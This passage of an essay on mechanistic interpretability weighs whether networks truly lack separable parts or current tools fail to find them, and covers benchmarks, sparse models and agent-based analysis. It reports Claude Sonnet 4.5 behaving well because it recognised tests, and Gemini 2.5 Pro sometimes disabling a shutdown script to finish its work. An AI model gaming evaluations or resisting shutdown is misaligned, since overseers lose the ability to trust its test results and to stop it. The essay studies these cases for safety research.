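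Noise in the benchmarks adds to the difficulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four SAE variants on 34 measures. Differences between the variants accounted for at least a fifth of the variation in scores on only seven measures. On the others, more than four fifths of the variation came from chance differences between training runs and between points in the same run.

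### Planted mechanisms

Parameter decomposition has done better on its positive controls, which are toy networks with planted mechanisms. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, such methods have recovered mechanisms that share neurons or involve several dimensions, as well as induction heads (attention heads that help continue a repeated pattern) in a small transformer. An earlier version of the method also recovered mechanisms spread over several layers.

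These successes may not carry over to real models, because researchers usually plant mechanisms that suit the method, with only a few in use on each input. The tests therefore measure how often the method succeeds on networks that meet its main assumption, but not on networks that don't. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits each mechanism into smaller pieces, and the researchers had to know which pieces belonged together. The later work on a language model added a procedure for grouping them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that no outside group has audited the method, and that nobody has tested against a known answer whether it separates real connections from the interference that superposition causes.

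Tests with planted mechanisms also don't measure false alarms. To measure those, researchers need networks that certainly lack parts of the stated kind. The column-counting proof rules out a one-bit split in every network that computes the four-input function *f*, so a tool that reports one there has raised a false alarm. A ten-input function whose outputs are set by coin tosses almost certainly has no one-bit split either, and researchers can generate as many of these functions as they need. They could train some networks on them and others on functions built from one-bit parts, then measure how often a tool misses parts and how often it raises false alarms on networks of the same size.

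### Testing for separability itself

Instead of looking for parts and judging the result afterwards, one can define separability first and then test for it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* does this for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. A classifier counts as decomposable if it can be rebuilt from components that meet three conditions:

1. Near the border between categories, the rebuilt classifier disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
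2. No two components overlap by more than γ, where the overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.
3. Each component leaves out at least a share η of the original network's units.

The border matters because two classifiers can agree on all the easy cases and still have different decision boundaries. The first condition alone would allow a "decomposition" into several complete copies of the network, which the other two conditions rule out. The experiments set ε at 10%, γ at 0.5 and η at 30%, and treated the fifth of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores as the border.

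The method makes one component for each category by keeping the weights fixed and learning which half of the neurons or channels to switch off. To focus on the boundary between categories, it alters examples until the classifier changes its answer, then repeatedly halves the distance between an example on one side and one on the other.

According to the abstract, language models largely pass and image classifiers frequently fail, but the results support this only weakly. BERT, a language model, passed on a task of sorting texts into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 0.36. The same kind of model failed on a task of sorting news into four categories, with 21.3% disagreement. Two image classifiers of different designs also failed, so only one of the four cases passed. The language failure could have many causes, since the two language tasks differ in subject and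 vocabulary as well as in the number of categories.

The paper concludes that decomposability depends on how a network represents information "rather than the decomposition method". Its own comparison of methods on the 14-category task points the other way:

| Method | Disagreement near the border | Overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, all units starting equal | 5.2% | 0.36 | yes |
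| Learned masks, units with large weights favoured at the start | 12.7% | 0.92 | no |
| Wanda (a pruning method), removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | no |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 | no |
| Pruning by statistical relevance to the category | 34.9% | 0.87 | no |

Four of the five methods would have led researchers to call this network inseparable, and changing the masks' starting values was enough to reverse that verdict. The image classifiers failed every method and setting the researchers tried, but BERT would have too if they had not tried the first one. For the image classifiers, the evidence supports the view that the methods are at fault.

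The pass has a weakness too, because two randomly chosen halves of the network would typically also stay under the limit of 0.5. On average, such halves share a quarter of the network's units and cover three quarters between them, so their overlap is one third. The measured 0.36 is slightly higher, which means the components differ about as much as random halves would. BERT may have so much spare capacity that many different halves could handle any given category. Learning two masks for the same category from different starting points could test this. If those masks overlapped no more than masks for different categories do, the separation would have nothing to do with the categories.

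Looking for one component per category can also miss parts that the categories share. An image classifier might have edge and texture detectors that each do a distinct job but are used by every category. The components for "cat" and "dog" would then share most of these detectors and fail the overlap condition. That failure would show at most that the network has no separate part for each category.

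Gauderis and colleagues propose a criterion that does not fix the parts in advance. A restructured description of a network is better if it saves at least as many bits in stating the parts and their connections as it adds in explaining the parts to a person. They apply this to their animal-and-colour model, which has 64 input numbers and chooses between two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection.

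| Description of the model | Weights | Components and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided table | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour pathways entangled | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour pathways separate | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The shortest description has separate pathways. If the 256 weights were random numbers, splitting the table into halves for animals and colours would save no weights and would add at least 32 bits for an extra component and connection. Here a saving in bits is evidence of structure, and the size of the saving gives some idea of how much structure there is.

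Gauderis and colleagues say that if a code gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret, the absence of a successful compression indicates that the components have no simpler interpretation. This holds if no compression exists, but researchers can only observe that they have not found one, and in general no procedure can prove that a description is the shortest possible. In the networks trained on modular multiplication, for example, a researcher who listed the numbers in their usual order would have found little to compress. Finding a shorter description can therefore confirm that parts exist, but failing to find one needs the same controls as any other failed search.

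### Two networks, one function

Both of these tests give a result about a particular network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that whether a solution is separable does not depend on the task alone, so studying the task cannot settle the matter. The researchers compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by calculating a colour for each position in the image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the usual way to reproduce the finished picture.

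The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but were organised differently inside. In the bred network, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful aspect of the skull, such as how far its mouth was open. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the left-right symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because aspects that should be independent affect one another.

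The comparison is limited because the networks are tiny and each draws only one picture. The researchers judged their organisation largely by eye, and visitors to Picbreeder may have favoured networks whose variations looked meaningful. The trained network might also have separable parts that would appear if its activations were described differently, for example after a rotation. The evidence that the bred network has separable parts is therefore stronger than the evidence that the trained one lacks them. Still, the pair shows that networks with identical behaviour can be organised very differently.

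Pairs like these are useful controls because both networks have the same task and data. If a tool reports the same parts in a network that computes *f* by adding its inputs and in one that has memorised the sixteen answers, its result reflects the task. If it reports separate parts in only one of them, the difference must come from the networks or from chance, which repeated runs can rule out.

### An order of work

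Researchers would need to take five steps before concluding that a network's integration is a fact about the network and not a limit of the tools. The order matters because each step provides a baseline for the later ones.

1. Name the class of parts, the inputs and the acceptable error before the search begins. If the test uses thresholds, work out what score random parts would get. An overlap limit of 0.5 looks strict until one notices that random halves score one third.

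2. Run the tool on positive and negative controls that resemble the network under study in size and training. The planted parts should include rare and weak ones, since SAEs find common features far more easily. The number of controls limits what a failure can show. A tool that succeeds on all of 20 positive controls could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it then fails on a real network, the probability of parts could be as high as 0.12, starting from 0.5 and assuming no false alarms. With 60 successes out of 60, the figure is about 0.05.

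3. Vary the effort, for example the size of the dictionary, the length of training and the random starting point. If the error is still falling when the money runs out, the search has not finished. If it levels off well above the level reached on positive controls, the class of parts probably does not fit. The number of parts is informative too. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their parameter decomposition half, twice or four times as many components, the number in active use hardly changed. In the transcoders they compared it with, it grew with the size of the dictionary, which suggests that the size of the tool was partly determining the number of "parts".

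4. Compare methods that rest on unrelated assumptions. Four types of SAE count as little more than one method here, because they all assume that activations are sums of a few directions. Parameter decomposition works on weights, which makes it a better second opinion, but it also assumes that only a few parts are in use at a time. A method that looks for parts that are always active would add more. Any parts that do turn up should also survive adversarial ablation. If two methods find different parts that both pass, the network is underdetermined and the verdict of integration is wrong.

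5. Report a bound instead of the bare statement that the network has no parts. A useful report might say that no set of up to 200 neurons reproduced the model's choice of verb within a stated error on the test sentences, and that the same search found 57 of 60 planted circuits of that size. Where a proof is possible, as it is for *f*, the bound can be much stronger, because no later tool will change it.

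## Is further interpretability work worthwhile under each reading?

Neither reading settles by itself whether further interpretability work is worthwhile. Looking for separable parts seems pointless if the network has none, and building better tools seems sensible if the existing ones were too weak to find the parts. But a search is worthwhile only if it has a reasonable chance of success, and people could spend the same money and effort on something else.

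Suppose that finding a network's parts is worth 100 in some unit, that a project to find them costs 10, and that the project succeeds 30% of the time if the parts exist. If *p* is the probability that they exist, the expected gain is

100 × 0.3 × *p* − 10.

The last row of this table changes the 30% to 5%:

| Probability that the parts exist | Chance of finding them if they do | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
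| 0.41 | 30% | +2.3 |
| 0.05 | 30% | −8.5 |
| 1 | 5% | −5 |

With the values in the table, a project is worthwhile only if its overall chance of success is above 10%. If the odds that the parts exist start out even, the probability falls to 0.41 after a tool with a 30% hit rate fails to find them, and to 0.05 after a tool with a 95% hit rate fails. Another project is still worthwhile after the weak tool fails, but not after the strong one does. In the last row, the parts certainly exist, so the method-limit reading is right, but the project isn't worthwhile because nobody has a promising way to find them.

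The 30% figure has to apply to the next project, given past failures, so the first row supports trying a new method but is a poor reason to repeat the old one.

Further searching can also be worthwhile under the ontological reading, because that reading covers only the parts in D. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed components to span several attention heads, they located a behaviour that no single head contained.

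The calculation also treats success as all or nothing, but partial results can be valuable, and some advances have not required taking a whole network apart. For example, according to Potts, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of register tokens improved transformers that process images.

### Measurable payoffs or complete understanding

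Researchers who publicly disagree about whether to continue disagree mostly about these quantities, and much less about whether networks have parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team that had studied Pythia's recall of athletes explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It calls progress toward that goal disappointing, in its own work and in other people's, and says the error left by methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "shows no signs of going away". The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and focuses particularly on the possibility that AI as capable as people arrives in two to five. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and calls it one bet among several.

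None of these reasons depends on which reading is correct. The SAE error might be a fault of the tool or a result of how the network stores information, but either way it makes success within ten years less likely.

The team now prefers proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can study in today's models and that resemble those they expect in future ones. In its main example, Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. By comparing a single pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They knew little about how the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no better than this simple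 method.

The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and concluded that reconstruction error is a poor measure of progress, because it was hard to say what a lower error meant when the error was still well above zero. It learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. SAEs did help researchers notice things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about a person.

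For exploratory work, the team sets a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and drops a direction that shows no promise by the end of it. A rough calculation shows why this can be worthwhile. If *p* is 0.3, the project above has an expected loss of 1. Suppose a pilot study costs 1, and looks promising 80% of the time if the parts exist and 20% of the time if they don't. It will look promising 38% of the time. When it does, the probability that the parts exist rises to 0.63, and the full project has an expected gain of about 9. Running the full project only after a promising pilot has an expected gain of 2.4, even after subtracting the pilot's cost. The pilot helps only because its results differ between networks with and without parts, and researchers need controls to check that they do.

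Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in the same month. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), summarises his argument that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deception in future systems, so researchers should aim for a complete account of how a model works. They can measure progress by starting with loose tests and moving to stricter ones as methods improve. The tests include whether a written description of a feature predicts its activity, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of complete understanding.

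There is good evidence for the first step of this argument, since the six components that seemed to explain the princess's "her" failed when an adversary adjusted the rest of the model. But the argument shows only that complete understanding would be very valuable, which raises the 100 in the calculation without changing the probability of success. If a network really has no usable parts, no amount of work can provide the guarantee Gao wants for that network, and someone who needs it has to use a different one. Gao's case is stronger on the method-limit reading, where the guarantee is possible, though it may be difficult to reach.

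Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach as high in robustness to deceptive models, low in scalability, and long-term in its impact. They rate the pragmatic approach as medium in robustness, high in scalability, and short-term in its impact. These ratings are judgements, and the high robustness rating assumes that researchers finish the decomposition. They also note that results from the ambitious approach still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

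The pragmatic approach may lead researchers to drop work that reveals how a network operates but does not improve a score, even though such work may matter later in ways nobody can predict. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than prompting it, and under this approach they have to beat prompting on the same task. The Google DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. This answer works better for hidden goals than for basic questions that nobody has a practical task for, such as whether a layer has any parts.

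### Explaining the network at a higher level

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks with weather and other complex systems, and conclude that mechanistic interpretability should get less funding. They would plan on the assumption that it will not work out, though they do not ask researchers to stop exploring it. Its share of attention, they argue, should depend on its track record, and they point out that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They would rather set safety goals directly and adjust a model's representations until it meets them.

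Higher-level explanation is useful on both readings. If integration is a fact about the network, a higher-level explanation may be the only compact account anyone can give, like the temperature formula for Simon's evenly linked building. If integration reflects a limit of the tools, a higher-level explanation is useful while the search for parts continues, and could suggest where to look.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a more ambitious version of this idea, called learning mechanics: a mathematical theory that would predict broad quantities, such as how well a network will perform on new data, from its architecture, training data and training procedure. The paper compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and predicts that the two will support each other. It argues that a theory of everything in a network would be useless,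 like a map as large as the world.

These theories are designed to predict the average case accurately and deliberately omit detail, so they would probably miss the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. The pair's own recommendation has the same problem, because a change that makes a model more honest on average might not make it honest in an unusual situation. Someone who explains a network at a higher level therefore still needs a separate way to find its rare failures.

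### Training networks to have parts

If the ontological reading is true, it is true of a particular network. Another network with the same abilities might have separable parts, so researchers can stop looking for such parts in the first and train a different one. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design. They see it as a practical route to the ambitious goal, but think it is unclear whether it can lead to complete understanding.

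In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections and can't spread one concept over many places, so the network has little opportunity to mix its computations.

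Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicted code about equally well, using 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

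One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One signal is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

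A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket where two were needed. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected mistake is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the small size of the circuit is.

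But the separation is incomplete. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. They studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they seemed simple.

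Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. The Google DeepMind team likewise sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for those models.

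They suggest two ways around this problem. The first is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, hoping that the same kinds of circuit also occur in dense models. The second is to train a sparse model together with a dense one, with simple maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The same procedure worked less well for a task about colons. A sparse model could also cover only one important subject, such as deception, instead of everything the dense model does.

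Without a bridge between a sparse model and a dense one, the parts of the sparse model are little evidence about the dense one. The two may produce the same outputs and still work differently inside, like the two networks that drew the same skull. The sparse models do show that these coding tasks don't require an integrated system. Harder tasks might, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

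In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of a sparse model they could interpret without choosing a task first. Their automatic procedure switches off one nonzero weight and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short program. One rule might pick out words such as "called" and "shouted".

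To test a rule, they switch the weight off everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. That has to undo at least three quarters of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the weight everywhere else may undo at most a quarter. The rule may not apply to more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten more samples |
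|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, but the sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule. Pythia's share of such weights falls from 12.0% to 0.4% under the strictest test, so most of its apparent successes were flukes. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. These weights may work in groups, or their rules may be too complicated for a short program. A successful rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

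In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) propose changing the hardware as well. They borrow the concepts of decomposition and localization from Bechtel and Richardson, and argue that a system is easier to explain the more it allows localization. Current AI chips exchange large amounts of data very quickly, which makes it easy to connect everything to everything. If communication were slow and low-bandwidth, designers would need units that do more on their own and send less to each other. This resembles Simon's near-decomposability, with the weak links built in from the start.

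Seet and colleagues support the idea with simpler kinds of model. A generalised additive model predicts a result by adding up a separate function of each input, so anyone can see what each input contributes. On small sets of tabular data, such models perform competitively with neural networks. But such a sum cannot compute even the larger of two numbers, and adding terms for combinations of inputs makes the model harder to read. They propose allowing these terms but penalising each one, so that training uses them only where they help enough.

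The proposal has not been tested on a trained network. Seet and colleagues compare six kinds of hardware and think that a computer made of tiny moving molecular parts would combine expressive units with high energy efficiency, but nobody can yet manufacture one. Their best example of a capable system with slow internal communication is the brain, which they concede is not interpretable in the sense they want. Powerful units may also only move the problem into the units, because each could itself be an integrated system. Seet and colleagues cite more modest evidence from Liu and colleagues, who penalised long connections during ordinary training. On small tasks, the networks became more modular and lost only a little accuracy.

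### Can AI agents make the search cheaper?

If a project costs 1 instead of 10, its expected gain becomes positive in the two rows of the first table where it was negative. When the probability that parts exist is 0.05, the expected gain rises from −8.5 to +0.5. When parts certainly exist but the chance of finding them is 5%, it rises from −5 to +4. Lower search costs would therefore weaken the case for stopping under either reading.

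Some steps in interpretability work have become much faster. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit in 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 49.1 seconds for the most accurate earlier method. Over 17 test cases, 16 of them synthetic, it made about as many errors, averaging 3.16 compared with 2.98. Most of its errors were missed connections, which make a network look more separable than it is.

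Describing what the parts do has also become cheap. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), it costs about 2.35 cents to have one language model describe a feature and another grade the description. A single prompt activated 4,188 features on average in a small Llama model, so describing them all would cost about $98. The paper's method cuts this to $2.35 by keeping at most 100. If each of the 10,000 components that Bushnaq and colleagues found cost the same to describe, the total would be $235, compared with about 830 hours of human reading. Ten million components would cost $235,000, compared with 400 years of reading.

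The results are less encouraging when agents have to explain how components work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The agent received a circuit, inspected each component's activity, proposed a role for it, wrote an experiment to test the proposal, and tried again if the test failed.

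The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best score was 0.59 out of 1 for written descriptions of the components and 83% for identifying the whole circuit's task. Neither score came from the language model that did best on labels. The agents' first ideas usually fitted what they had observed, and most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code without errors but designed weaker experiments. Companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

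Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing the steps. It intervened on the network to check its explanation in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the answer from examples without loading the network. It identified the tasks as often as the structured agent did. An agent can therefore give a correct description without learning anything about the mechanism.

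The agent's results depended heavily on the model behind it when it described the ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human judges marked eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct and two as partly correct. They marked one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions as correct, two as partly correct and seven as wrong. Gemini's agent often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one that caused it.

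It is also hard to know how well agents do on natural circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with the published analyses of six circuits. The agent looked competitive, but the language model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that designed its own experiments did no better overall than a single request to a language model with a fixed set of results attached. Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a broader sample of text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

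Both studies gave the agents a circuit that someone had already located, so neither tested whether an agent can tell that a network has no parts. An agent asked for each component's role will usually name one, even in an integrated system.

False alarms of this kind could cancel the savings. In the project that costs 1, with a 0.05 probability that parts exist, if the agent also reports parts in 20% of networks that have none, only about 7% of its reports would be right. If a person has to spend 5 to check each report, the expected gain of 0.5 becomes a loss of 0.5. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the expected gain is still 0.3. Barez and colleagues recommend testing automated methods on features whose explanations researchers already know, publishing the error rates, and having experts review a random sample of results, for example 5%. They warn that a single explaining model can repeat the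 same mistake across every feature it describes, so a thousand explanations that agree may be little more evidence than one.

### What each reading recommends

Anyone who gives up on finding parts will rely more on behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does. Such tests can be enough. The Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt stated that the shutdown did, the model always complied. Behavioural tests can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score, but its behaviour in the test was misleading, and researchers needed access to its activations to discover this. They did not need a full decomposition, so some of the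 help that activations provide may be available even for a network without separable parts.

| Option | Ontological reading: the network has no parts of the stated kind | Method-limit reading: the searches so far found none |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the tools | Stop looking for that kind of part. Look for another kind if there is a specific reason to expect it. | Continue if a new method has a good enough chance of success for its cost. Test it on controls first. |
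| Changing the training | The most direct way to get a network with parts, if the loss of ability or the extra computation is acceptable. | Less urgent, but useful for building controls and for learning which circuits to look for in dense models. |
| Explaining at a higher level | Possibly the best compact account of this network. Look for rare failures separately. | Useful now, and a possible guide to where the parts are. |
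| Relying on behavioural tests | They carry most of the weight, so check whether the model recognises them. | Necessary until researchers find the parts, and afterwards as a test of what the parts predict. |
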